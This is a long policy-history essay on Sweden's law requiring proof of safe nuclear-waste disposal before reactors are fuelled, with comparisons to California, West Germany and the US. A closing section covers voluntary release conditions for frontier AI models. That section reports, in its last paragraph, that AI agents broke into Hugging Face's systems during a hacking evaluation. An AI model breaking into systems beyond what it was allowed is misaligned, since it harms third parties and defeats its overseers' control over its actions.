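| How safe it must be | "absolutely safe" (*helt säker*) | acceptable "with regard to safety and radiation protection" |
| Disposal routes named | Reprocessing or direct disposal | None |
| Further research | No requirement | A programme of the research and development needed |
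| Who decides | The Government | The Government |

The loss of "absolutely" is the most obvious change, but the loss of "where" may matter more. The Government relied on "where" when it refused the first applications in 1978 over the rock, and the Inspectorate's geologists thought the companies had failed to meet that requirement. Cramér and colleagues, citing a 1993 study, and Folkkampanjen both report that seven of the eight geologists rejected Sternö. Under the 1984 wording, an owner had to show that a method existed, and the Act did not mention a place.

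The bill's explanatory text restored some of what the section left out. An application had to describe the form of the waste, the layout of the store and the transport. The store had to isolate the waste so well, and for so long, that any leakage would be acceptable, and the owner had to consider wars, accidents and natural processes. This openly allowed some leakage. The 1977 bill had referred to keeping the waste apart from all life, although the parliamentary committee that handled it had ruled out a "draconian" reading.

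Dahl's bill justified dropping "absolutely safe" on the grounds that, if the Government certified a method in those terms, people might conclude that the companies no longer needed to continue their research. She also wanted to stop tying waste policy to particular solutions, as the Stipulation Act had done. This was a real concern, because Sweden had planned on reprocessing for years and then dropped the plan. The argument about research was also convenient, however, because an owner has not shown a method to be absolutely safe if it still needs a great deal of research.

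### The duty to do research

An owner had to present a research programme to get a fuelling permit, and all licence holders then had to maintain one jointly. The programme had to cover at least the next six years, and the companies had to submit it to the Government every three years. It had to be comprehensive, which meant reporting on alternatives to the companies' preferred method. The National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel commented on it and collected the safety authorities' views, and the Government could set conditions for the next round.

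In their first plan, the companies proposed to explore possible sites until about 1990, narrow them to two or three, and study those in detail, eventually with a shaft and experimental tunnels. They expected to apply for approval of a final site around 2000.

The Government could revoke a licence if an owner seriously neglected this research. Dahl conceded in her bill that this would be difficult. The owners shared one programme, so it would be hard to blame a weakness on a particular reactor, and closing a reactor would affect everyone who used its electricity. She therefore proposed that the authorities first threaten a fine, or take over some of the research at the owners' expense. Cramér and colleagues reviewed the Government's decisions on the programmes up to the 2007 one and found that it had asked for additional material three times. They found no case in which the state had imposed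 a fine or taken over the research. Critical comments could therefore shape the programme, but mostly through persuasion.

### The last two permits

In June 1984 the Government allowed the owners to fuel Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 under the new Act, on the basis of KBS-3. In two almost identical decisions, it considered the reviewers' comments and found "on an overall assessment" that it could give permission. The permits ran until 2010 at the latest, and both reactors started operating in 1985.

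The Government required the companies to deal with the reviewers' points about KBS-3 in their 1986 research report. It also said it would not make a final choice of disposal method until Swedish and international research had provided more knowledge. The companies could now load the fuel first and answer the remaining questions two years later, whereas in 1978 doubts about the rock had kept two finished reactors empty through the winter.

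The Government did not reopen the earlier fuelling decisions. The four reactors approved on the basis of KBS-1 kept their permits, although KBS-1 dealt with vitrified waste from reprocessing and the companies no longer expected to reprocess most of their fuel. The Government had foreseen this possibility in the permits of 1979 and 1980, which all had time limits and listed the continuing examination of direct disposal as one possible reason for new conditions. Barsebäck 2, which had started with only a reprocessing contract, had a permit until the end of 1990. Its owner had to apply again by 1989 with a reprocessing agreement, a study of final storage or another method.

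The general duties in the 1984 Act also covered the five oldest reactors, which the Stipulation Act had left out. Section 10 made anyone with a licence for nuclear activities responsible for handling and storing the waste safely.

### A weaker standard or a workable one

Parliament arguably weakened the standard. The new Act required an "acceptable" method of disposal, whereas the Stipulation Act had required "absolutely safe" disposal and a place for it. The timing also looks bad, because the Government already had the two applications when it proposed the new test to parliament. Under the 1956 Act, the state could withdraw a licence in the public interest, but the 1984 Act allowed this only for a serious breach by the owner or exceptional safety reasons. The Centre Party and the Left Party Communists complained that the bill lacked detailed rules.

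The committee that prepared the new law included members from all five parliamentary parties, among them the anti-nuclear Centre, and agreed unanimously to drop "absolutely safe". In 1977 the Council on Legislation, which examines bills before parliament votes, had suggested "safe" instead, but Olof Johansson, then the energy minister, refused. The Left Party Communists argued at the time that nobody could meet the stricter wording, and that parliament should close all the reactors if it meant what it said.

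The old standard had also lost most of its force before parliament replaced it. Cramér and colleagues call the Stipulation Act "toothless" in the end, because the 1979 approval is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording or with Johansson's explanation of it. KBS-3 would therefore probably have passed the old test as well. It had a far more durable canister than KBS-1 and data from more sites than the companies had in 1979, when the Government accepted a weaker case. The new wording thus probably made little difference to whether the last two reactors received fuel.

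The new law made more difference to what came afterwards. The owners of all twelve reactors now had to pay for the waste, carry on with research and report on it regularly, none of which the Stipulation Act had required. These duties were better suited to keeping work going on a problem that would take decades to solve, but they gave the state less power to force an answer than it had when an empty reactor was costing its owner money every week.

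Dahl's stated reason for changing the wording was to stop people from treating the question as closed, but the change did not do that either. In 1986 SwedPower, an organisation representing three power companies, wrote that Swedish law obliged the owner of a new reactor to prove that its waste could be disposed of safely. It added, as quoted by Goldstick, "This proof has been provided by the Swedish utilities". The Government had been more cautious in 1984, when it approved the fuelling and put off the choice of method.

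Sweden had no more reactors to start, so in 1987 parliament replaced the fuelling test in section 6 with a ban on preparing to build new reactors.

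## How the KBS claims fared after the reactors started

Sweden's last two reactors started in 1985, and from then on no reactor had to wait for a judgement on the KBS reports. SKB, the reactor owners' waste company, still had to build a repository that would keep the waste safely in deep rock, as the reports claimed was possible, and more than forty years later Sweden has not buried any canisters of spent fuel.

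| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1984 | The Government lets the owners fuel the last two reactors, relying on KBS-3 |
| 1985 | Clab, the central pool for spent fuel, opens at Oskarshamn |
| 1995 | SKB inaugurates the Äspö underground laboratory near Oskarshamn |
| Early 2000s | SKB investigates sites beside the Forsmark and Oskarshamn power stations |
| 2009 | SKB chooses Forsmark |
| 16 March 2011 | SKB applies for permission to build |
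| January 2018 | The environmental court advises the Government to refuse unless SKB produces more evidence; the regulator advises approval |
| 27 January 2022 | The Government approves the repository |
| 24 October 2024 | The environmental court issues its permit |
| 15 January 2025 | SKB breaks ground |
| October 2025 | The Supreme Court lets the permit stand |

SKB may not excavate any rock until Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, the regulator, approves a preliminary safety report that SKB submitted in January 2025. Östhammars kommun, the host municipality, still listed that approval as outstanding in June 2026. Its bulletin *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026) lists only work above ground, such as clearing forest and starting on a water treatment plant. Press accounts can make the project sound further along than it is. For example, in April 2026 taz's *Schweden schwört auf Kupferkapseln* (2026)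 described work on a huge underground tunnel system.

The first copper canisters will probably be buried in Finland, whose nuclear industry adopted the KBS-3 method. The Finnish company Posiva received its operating licence in October 2026, the world's first for a used fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva had not yet set a starting date.

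### Dates, sites and rock

KBS expected to bury waste from 2020 at the earliest. The companies' first research plan scheduled the site application for around 2000, but they applied in 2011. According to ANS's *Sweden begins construction of spent fuel repository* (2025), disposal is due to begin in the 2030s and the repository to reach its full extent in the 2080s. SKB expects about ten years of work after the regulator's approval, so disposal is likely to start at least 15 years after KBS's earliest date. The Stipulation Act set no deadline, and the delay does not in itself make the repository unsafe. Older fuel is also cooler, which slightly reduces the demands on the canisters.

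SKB did not return to Sternö, the peninsula whose rock had persuaded the Government in 1979, so nobody finished checking whether the site was suitable. This does not refute the 1979 decision, which never committed the companies to using Sternö. The broader claim that Sweden had other rock at least as good has held up better. SKB's two final candidate sites were near Finnsjön and Kråkemåla, the other areas that KBS had judged satisfactory in its first report. Local consent strongly influenced the choice, because SKB investigated only where the municipality agreed.

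The idea of nearly fracture-free rock persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. SKB had come to rely mainly on the canister and clay, but when it had to choose between Forsmark and Oskarshamn, it again compared their fractures and chose Forsmark, where the major ones were farther apart. According to *Model or Muddle?*, the choice surprised many people because the Äspö experiments had built up confidence in how copper and clay behaved in the rock near Oskarshamn.

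The critics overstate the inconsistency here. Fewer fractures mean less water and so less sulphide reaching the copper, so SKB could prefer Forsmark to protect the canister. In dry rock, however, the canister's heat could evaporate what little water arrives before the clay gets wet enough to swell, leaving salt on the copper. The environmental court later asked SKB about this process, known as the sauna effect.

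KBS-1, the report behind four reactors' permits, had no successor because Sweden gave up reprocessing. In the overview *Irradiated Nuclear Reactor Fuel Management in Sweden* (2019), the anti-nuclear campaigner Goldstick puts the fuel Sweden sent to La Hague at 57 tonnes, compared with 620 in the 1978 contract. So the companies did not use either the glass-filled canister or the French contract as planned, though the Government had accepted both as proof in 1979.

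### The canister and the copper dispute

The canister became more important to the safety case as confidence in the rock declined, but its copper wall became thinner. SKB's present design has 49 millimetres of copper, about a quarter of the thickness in KBS-2, around a cast-iron insert that gives the canister strength. A pit could go through that wall after roughly 800,000 years, by the Corrosion Institute's 1978 figures. SKB relies on later research that predicts much shallower pits.

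The Institute had also assumed that water free of dissolved oxygen hardly corrodes copper. In 2007 Peter Szakálos, Gunnar Hultquist and colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm challenged that assumption. They had kept copper in such water and detected hydrogen. They proposed that the copper was taking oxygen from the water molecules themselves and releasing the hydrogen.

Chemists do not dispute that water can corrode copper to a minute extent. In the simplest reaction, two atoms of copper and one molecule of water produce copper oxide and hydrogen. As the hydrogen builds up, it drives the reaction in reverse. According to standard data, the two directions balance at a hydrogen pressure of about 10⁻¹⁶ of an atmosphere, so the corrosion stops almost as soon as it begins. The Stockholm researchers reported far more hydrogen than this, which would require a corrosion product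 missing from the standard tables.

If water alone could corrode copper, the 1978 argument had a flaw, because it relied on corrosive substances being scarce, and a canister in wet clay has an unlimited supply of water. The damage would then depend on how fast the hydrogen produced by the reaction escaped. If, for illustration, the reaction stopped once hydrogen reached a thousandth of an atmosphere, then at a typical diffusion rate through 40 centimetres of dense clay, enough hydrogen would escape to allow about a tenth of a millimetre of corrosion in a million years. That much would be harmless, but the estimate holds only while the clay stays in place and nothing near the canister, such as bacteria, uses up the hydrogen. Critics had already been asking whether repeated ice ages could damage the barriers.

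Other laboratories repeated the experiments, partly with SKB's money. Hydrogen is hard to interpret in such a test because copper contains some from its manufacture and steel vessels also release it. Researchers at Uppsala University used very pure copper and water, compared vessels with and without copper, and found no sign of continuing corrosion. SKB's funding is a reason for caution, but a test with a copper-free control is better evidence than one without, and on balance the repeat experiments support SKB's position. In December 2025 the environmental group Milkas (2025) was still asking the authorities to heed the Stockholm findings and require a full-scale test. taz reports that some corrosion experts fear leaks after only 100 years.

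### Why the court and the Government differed

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority reviewed SKB's application under the Nuclear Activities Act of 1984 while the Land and Environment Court reviewed it under the Environmental Code. According to the *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017), the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, which advises the Government, told the court in 2016 that questions crucial to judging the application still lacked satisfactory answers.

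Goldstick sums up the two opinions of 2018 as "No, Unless" from the court and "Yes, Providing" from the regulator. The court had doubts about how the canister would withstand corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting and cracking caused by sulphide, and brittleness caused by hydrogen, and about how radiation would affect these processes. The regulator had pressed SKB on copper for years and knew about the same uncertainties, but thought SKB could deal with them during later licensing steps.

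The court and the regulator disagreed more about when the proof was due than about copper. The court wanted the evidence before the Government gave its approval. The regulator could accept less evidence at that stage because it would have further chances to refuse, before excavation and before operation. Johansson and Steen had pointed to the same difficulty in 1978, over the word "shown" in the Stipulation Act.

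The Government sided with the regulator. It also had evidence that the court had not seen, because SKB had submitted more material on the canister in 2019. The court's opinion was only advice, as the Environmental Code leaves the decision on such a facility to ministers. SKB's *The review process* explains that the case then went back to the court and the regulator to set conditions. In 2024 the court issued a permit for the repository it had advised against six years earlier, because it was no longer deciding whether SKB could build.

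### Where the fuel has been meanwhile

Nearly all the spent fuel is still stored in water. Ships carry it from the power stations to Clab, whose pools lie about 30 metres down in the rock. Clab held 5,740 tonnes around 2014. The Government has since allowed SKB to store up to 11,000 tonnes there, according to a decision by Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (2022).

Because the spent fuel is still in storage pools, SKB has been able to change its plans without digging up waste. It dropped reprocessing, replaced titanium with copper, halved the copper's thickness twice and moved from Sternö to Forsmark, and these changes required only new drawings and studies. If the Stockholm researchers had turned out to be right, SKB could have chosen another metal. A mistake in 1979 about the canister or the rock was therefore much less dangerous than it would have been if burial had begun soon after the reactors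 started.

Spent fuel can stay in Clab's pools only while somebody maintains them. The cooling needs electricity, and the municipality of Oskarshamn wants Clab closed eventually. SKB estimates that the twelve reactors will produce 11,404 tonnes in total, slightly more than Clab is allowed to hold, so it has looked into dry storage in case the repository is late. Mistakes will also become harder to correct with each canister SKB buries, until it seals the last of about 6,000 towards the end of the century. Running the reactors has produced waste that no later correction can remove. The six reactors that had to pass a waste test before fuelling are all still running, while the other six have closed, mostly because they were older.

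SKB still has to satisfy the state as the project proceeds. The court's permit requires it to have a control programme and follow developments elsewhere, according to Östhammars kommun (2026), and in the spring of 2026 the regulator was consulting on further conditions. In its March 2026 opinion on the companies' latest research programme, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten found progress towards disposal of all the waste but wanted a fuller account of the plans for long-lived waste other than fuel. The Government approved the programme's continuation on 18 June (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026). Goldstick points out that the Government never formally approved the KBS-3 method itself in its first twelve reviews of these programmes. It did so only with the licence in 2022.

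The 1981 fund has also lasted. At the end of 2017 it held 67 billion kronor, and the companies were still paying into it. The remaining costs for all the reactors' waste were estimated at 98 billion kronor.

### What the law asks of new reactors

In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to allow new reactors again, but it did not bring back the requirement to prove that their waste could be disposed of safely. From January 2011 a new reactor had to stand on an existing site and replace an old one that would shut permanently.

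Parliament removed the site restriction and a cap of ten reactors from January 2024. Näringsutskottet's *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2023), the parliamentary committee's report, describes the debate over whether the waste rules should come first. The Government accepted that new reactors might need new waste rules, but said there would be time to write them while companies prepared their applications. The Social Democrats preferred to have all the legislation ready first, and the Left Party objected that no safe method of disposal existed. Parliament thus reversed the order of 1977, allowing new reactors first and leaving the waste rules for later.

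In 2026, Parliament enacted a law on Government approval of nuclear facilities (2026:585). The Government's draft, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (Regeringen 2026), requires an applicant to explain how it intends to take care of its spent fuel and waste. The Government may approve a reactor only if *förutsättningar* (the necessary conditions) exist for taking care of them. Swedish law therefore ties new reactors to a waste solution again, though more loosely than the Stipulation Act did. The draft does not require a finished method or a named site, and it sets no safety standard for disposal. The clause also applies only to companies that choose the new procedure. Companies that use the ordinary procedure under the Environmental Code must show that a reactor's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, which may include its waste.

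The new test has a clear advantage over the old one because it comes before construction. If a minister refuses an application now, the result is some wasted planning costs rather than a finished but unused reactor and a claim for compensation. Licensing can also take account of an agreement to dispose of waste abroad, which resembles the old reprocessing route. Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2026:591* (2026) allows such an agreement only if the receiving country belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and follows its safety standards, among other conditions.

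New applicants have a licensed design, KBS-3, which nobody had in 1977, but they cannot simply adopt it. A government inquiry into waste from new reactors (Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige*, 2025) argued that owners of light-water reactors, the ordinary kind, could assume that KBS-3 needed no further basic research. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten replied that this is true only if the fuel and the site match what it has already licensed. This caution matters more for designs such as the lead-cooled reactor of Blykalla, one of the first applicants.

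The Forsmark repository has room only for the twelve old reactors' waste, so new reactors will need another. POWER's *Blykalla, Studsvik File for Up to 1.7 GW of New Swedish Nuclear* reports that in May 2026 the Government proposed to take on a share of the fixed costs, which it put at 122 billion kronor, with authority for 61 billion more if costs rise. The state's liability could run from 2035 to 2159. Ministers want to spare the first company from paying for a system that later reactors would share, but the state would carry the risk if those reactors were never built. According to Європейська правда's *Швеція планує витратити майже $20 млрд на сховище ядерних відходів* (2026), the leader of the Centre Party, which had fought for the Stipulation Act, called the spending "absolutely unreasonable" and wanted the power companies to pay for their own waste.

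## Other countries' laws tying reactors to waste disposal

In 1976, the year before Sweden's Stipulation Act, California passed a law that also made reactors depend on a solution for their waste. West Germany's federal and state leaders agreed on similar rules in May 1977, the month the Swedish Act came into force. In the United States, a 1979 court ruling led the federal nuclear regulator to examine whether a disposal site for the country's waste would ever be available.

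### California's ban

California bars construction of new reactors until its Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The Commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). If the Commission repeats the finding, the legislature can overturn it by statute.

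California's law requires a disposal method but does not mention a site. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes the ban as lasting until the federal government "implements a solution", which sounds stricter. The difference has never mattered, because the Commission has never made the finding that would lift the ban. Finland's new repository might help prove that a technology exists, but an American agency would still have to approve one.

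According to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, the law exempts four reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. So unlike the Swedish Act, it did not leave finished reactors unfuelled.

California's legislature wrote the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. Proposition 15 would have had the state judge whether a disposal method was safe, whereas the law left that to the federal government. This difference probably saved the law when two power companies sued in 1978, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. The Supreme Court agreed that safety was a federal matter and said a state ban based on safety would be invalid, but it accepted California's claim that its reasons were economic. The state argued that without a disposal method, storage pools would fill up, reactors might have to shut, and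 nobody could estimate the cost of the waste.

The economic reasons were real, but no others could survive in court. The judges declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because the state could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, writes that the unanimous ruling surprised many observers.

The companies could not meet the condition by themselves, since they could neither run the federal waste programme nor approve its technology. The Senate had tried to help them in 1982 by adding a clause to a waste bill that would have declared conditions like California's satisfied. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not meant the final Act to decide this for the states.

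California's ban is still in force after fifty years. A 2026 bill, AB 2647, would have exempted reactors whose designs the federal regulator had licensed, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). Days before its first committee hearing, its backers reduced it to a study. The legislature passed that version in August, and Newsroom America lists it among the bills Governor Newsom signed at the end of September. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about reaching their clean energy goals. New Jersey has gone further. In 2026 it replaced its own waste condition, which dated from the 1970s, with a requirement for modern waste storage, according to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. Nobody had met the old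 condition, and supporters of the change called it obsolete.

California's ban probably did stop reactors at first, but it may not be the main thing keeping them out now. In 1980 a federal trial court found that the two companies challenging the law would revive their plans if the courts struck down the waste rules and some related provisions. By then Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least 10 million dollars on one project before giving notice of an application. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes a different view of the present from Ralph Cavanagh, whose name is on the state's side of the 1983 case. He said that no Californian power company had shown the slightest interest in building a reactor, because of the cost.

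### West Germany and Gorleben

West Germany required progress on waste disposal rather than a finished technology. An amendment to its Atomic Energy Act, in force from September 1976, obliged reactor operators to reuse their spent fuel or dispose of it in an orderly way. Principles issued in May 1977 set out how applicants had to prove they had provided for this. Most were expected to rely on a planned national centre, where industry would reprocess the fuel and the state would bury the waste in a salt dome underneath.

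An applicant relying on the centre could get a first construction permit once the authorities had provisionally chosen a suitable site, the industry had applied to build the first part of the centre, and two expert commissions had judged the whole project feasible in principle. "Feasible" meant that the necessary knowledge and technical means existed or could be obtained in time.

Two of these steps were complete before the leaders agreed on the principles. The state of Lower Saxony had picked Gorleben, a village near the East German border, in February 1977, and the industry had applied in March. The commissions gave a unanimous favourable opinion in October. On 30 November, less than seven months after the conditions had been agreed, the federal government told parliament that they were met (Bundesregierung, 1977).

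The commissions were certain that the Gorleben dome could take low-level and medium-level waste. They only expected it to contain enough suitable salt for high-level waste, because it was so large, and said boreholes and possibly shafts would have to confirm this. The government was still telling its repository agency to apply for permission to drill. So West Germany accepted an argument much like the one the Swedish Government rejected the following year, when it demanded evidence about a body of rock that had been measured.

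The West German rules were stricter than the Swedish Act in another way. Before a reactor could operate, its owner had to prove that it had licensed storage or binding contracts to cover its spent fuel for the next six years, and had to keep renewing that proof. Owners of reactors already running had to provide the same proof by the time their pools were full. The Stipulation Act required no such renewal and exempted reactors already running. But a company could satisfy the six-year rule with storage alone, or by sending fuel to Cogema in France, so the rule did not bring final disposal any closer.

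The government said its policy of "constructive compulsion" had pushed the power companies into planning and paying for the centre. It had an interest in saying so, but the companies had founded a joint company with 100 million marks of capital and commissioned the engineering work.

The centre was dropped after Lower Saxony refused the reprocessing plant in 1979. That September, the federal and state leaders agreed that the proof would also require further progress on final disposal. Gorleben was the only site under investigation, so every reactor's proof now depended on it. According to the federal environment ministry's draft review, *Bericht zur Frage der politischen Einflussnahme auf den Zwischenbericht der PTB*, this put officials under considerable pressure to certify progress and prevent doubts about the site.

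The draft describes how that pressure worked in 1983, when the PTB, the agency in charge of the repository, was preparing a report on whether to sink shafts at Gorleben. Its scientists wanted to explore other sites, at least from the surface, because they were unsure that the layers above the salt would hold back some of the radioactive elements if water got in. At a meeting on 11 May, officials from the chancellor's office objected that naming another site would devalue Gorleben, and the interior ministry told the agency to leave other sites out. Two days later the research ministry asked the agency by telex to move the water accident "somewhat" away from the centre of its summary.

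The agency followed the instruction. A draft of its report had said that, in this accident, it could not yet prove compliance with the safety criteria for every radioactive element, but the final summary said only that the calculations did not yet allow firm conclusions. In July the cabinet decided not to explore alternatives.

This account comes from an unfinished ministry review written in or after September 2009, so it is not a neutral finding. In 1985 the government denied giving any instruction, but the review quotes a participant's notes from the meeting and letters from two of the agency's officials, which make the denial hard to believe. A Bundestag commission later reported that neither it nor an earlier parliamentary inquiry could agree on a common history of Gorleben.

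The dispute over the Gorleben site lasted almost four decades. *Entsorgungsbericht BaWue 2015* (2015) explains that the law has forbidden power companies to send fuel for reprocessing since 2005, and that they have had to build stores beside their reactors because there is no repository. Germany then restarted its search for a site. In 2020 the federal company running the search excluded the Gorleben dome, which had helped to justify reactor permits since 1977, on geological grounds.

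### "Waste confidence" in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US federal regulator, never had a law like California's or Sweden's to apply. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the commission to stop licensing reactors until it determined that a permanent disposal method existed. The commission refused, saying that disposal plans were progressing and that fuel could stay in storage meanwhile.

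In 1979 a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a case brought by Minnesota, sent the question of waste storage and disposal back to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened a general proceeding that October. In the resulting *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1984), known as the "waste confidence" decision, the commission found "reasonable assurance" that safe disposal was feasible, that a repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, and that the fuel could be stored safely until then. The findings applied to all reactors, so opponents could not reopen the question each time a company applied for a licence.

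No repository had opened by 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) replaced that date with an assurance that enough capacity would be available "when necessary". This gave the public very little assurance, because almost nothing could prove the forecast wrong.

The appeals court struck the update down in June 2012. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Waste Confidence*, the court found gaps in how the update dealt with leaks and fires in storage pools, and with what would happen if the country never secured permanent disposal. The commission then stopped all licensing decisions that relied on the rule.

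The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), which replaced the Waste Confidence Decision, rests on a study of the environmental effects of storing spent fuel after a reactor's licence ends, including the case in which nobody ever builds a repository. Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Replace Waste Confidence Decision, Ends Licensing Suspension* (2014) reports that the new rule ended a two-year halt to final decisions on licences and renewals.

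The regulator thus stopped relying on a prediction of when disposal would be available. This was more honest than saying "when necessary", but it also meant that licensing no longer depended on whether anyone would solve the disposal problem. *Nuclear Waste Storage Decision Poses Long-Term Public Health Risks* (2014), from NRDC, the group behind the 1977 petition, argues that the study did not do what the court had ordered. Several challengers went back to court, without success according to NEIS, an anti-nuclear organisation with no reason to play down a victory.

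### Why the outcomes differed

| | What had to be shown | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A demonstrated, federally approved disposal technology | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | A lasting ban on new reactors |
| West Germany | A chosen site, an application and a favourable expert opinion; later, six years' provision for fuel | Federal and state governments, advised by expert commissions | Condition met by progress and plans |
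| United States | Reasonable assurance of disposal and safe storage; since 2014, the effects of storage | The regulator itself | A general finding, with licensing halted for two years |
| Sweden | How and where storage could be absolutely safe; from 1984, an acceptable method | The Government, advised by the regulator | Permits for all six waiting reactors |

The laws differed most clearly in who could produce the proof. Swedish companies could commission a design and drill holes, so they could respond to a refusal by doing more work. West German companies could file an application and sign contracts. In California, a company could only wait for the federal government, which had no deadline under the state law and lost nothing if the condition stayed unmet.

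It also mattered whether the rule concerned the present or the future. California's rule requires a technology that already exists. The West German and American tests accepted a forecast that a means of disposal would arrive in time, which an applicant or regulator can make long before anybody can check it. The Swedish Act was in between, because the companies had to show at the time that storage could take place in the future.

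A Swedish minister who refused permission would have left finished reactors without fuel and faced claims for compensation, whereas California's ban blocked only plants that nobody had built, because it exempted existing reactors. Gorleben suggests that high stakes can also distort the evidence, since officials had reason to protect the site on which the permits depended. Something similar may have happened in Sweden, where the Inspectorate's board approved Sternö over the objections of its geologists, although nobody has produced comparable internal notes on that decision.

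The people applying the rules could also change some of them more easily than others. The American regulator revised its own finding when the forecast proved wrong, and the West German principles provided for regular revision of what counted as progress. In California and Sweden only the legislature could change the test, as the Swedish parliament did in 1984.

Four cases can't show which of these features mattered most, because no case has just one of them. California, for example, had a strict test, relied on an outsider to supply the proof, and could refuse reactors with little loss. The California and United States cases also aren't independent, because the federal failure to open a repository both kept California's condition unmet and undermined the US regulator's forecasts. If the United States had a working repository, California's ban, the strictest of the four rules, would probably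 have ended under its own terms decades ago, and California might now look like a place that solved its waste problem first.

The table leaves out political and economic differences. Swedish voters accepted the waiting reactors in a referendum, and high costs may have kept new reactors out of California even without a ban.

The table shows what happened to reactors, and the rules look different when judged by progress on disposal. Neither Germany nor the United States has opened a repository for its reactors' spent fuel. Sweden has a licensed site, but it chose that site 25 years after dropping the Stipulation Act, so the waste fund and the duty to do research may well have contributed more than the requirement to show safe disposal before fuelling. Comparing countries that had a fund and research duty with countries that did not would be a better way to check this than comparing these four.

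## Conditions on releasing AI models, 2023 to 2026

Governments imposed the waste conditions on reactor owners. Starting in 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models wrote most of the release conditions themselves, and they also judge for themselves whether they have met those conditions. Later laws in Europe and the United States mainly require companies to publish such rules and follow them.

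### Thresholds and decision-makers

The companies' policies rest on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Each company tests its new models, and if one reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards were insufficient.

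OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the revised version's two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical limit.

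At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to a trust that elects some of the directors.

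Under a threshold, a company can proceed if its tests find nothing alarming. A safety case, a structured argument used in nuclear power and aviation, would also require the company to explain why that result is good evidence of safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a limited version of this. For models above a certain level, it called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

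### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic made the clearest early promise, committing not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk at an acceptable level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates this commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause.

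Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, narrowed this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone, and lists the commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix.

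The main argument for the change is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic (2026) also said the revision came from two years' experience and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy requires regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and has rules on when outside reviewers examine them.

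Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The criticism is strong. A promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and version 3.0 lifts the promise in that situation. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is. But a pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that its managers no longer believed in would probably have failed when it was needed. The episode shows that a voluntary condition does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic had published four further versions by July 2026.

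After narrowing the promise, Anthropic still delayed pre-training of its new advanced models by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a new model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework had its first test at the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

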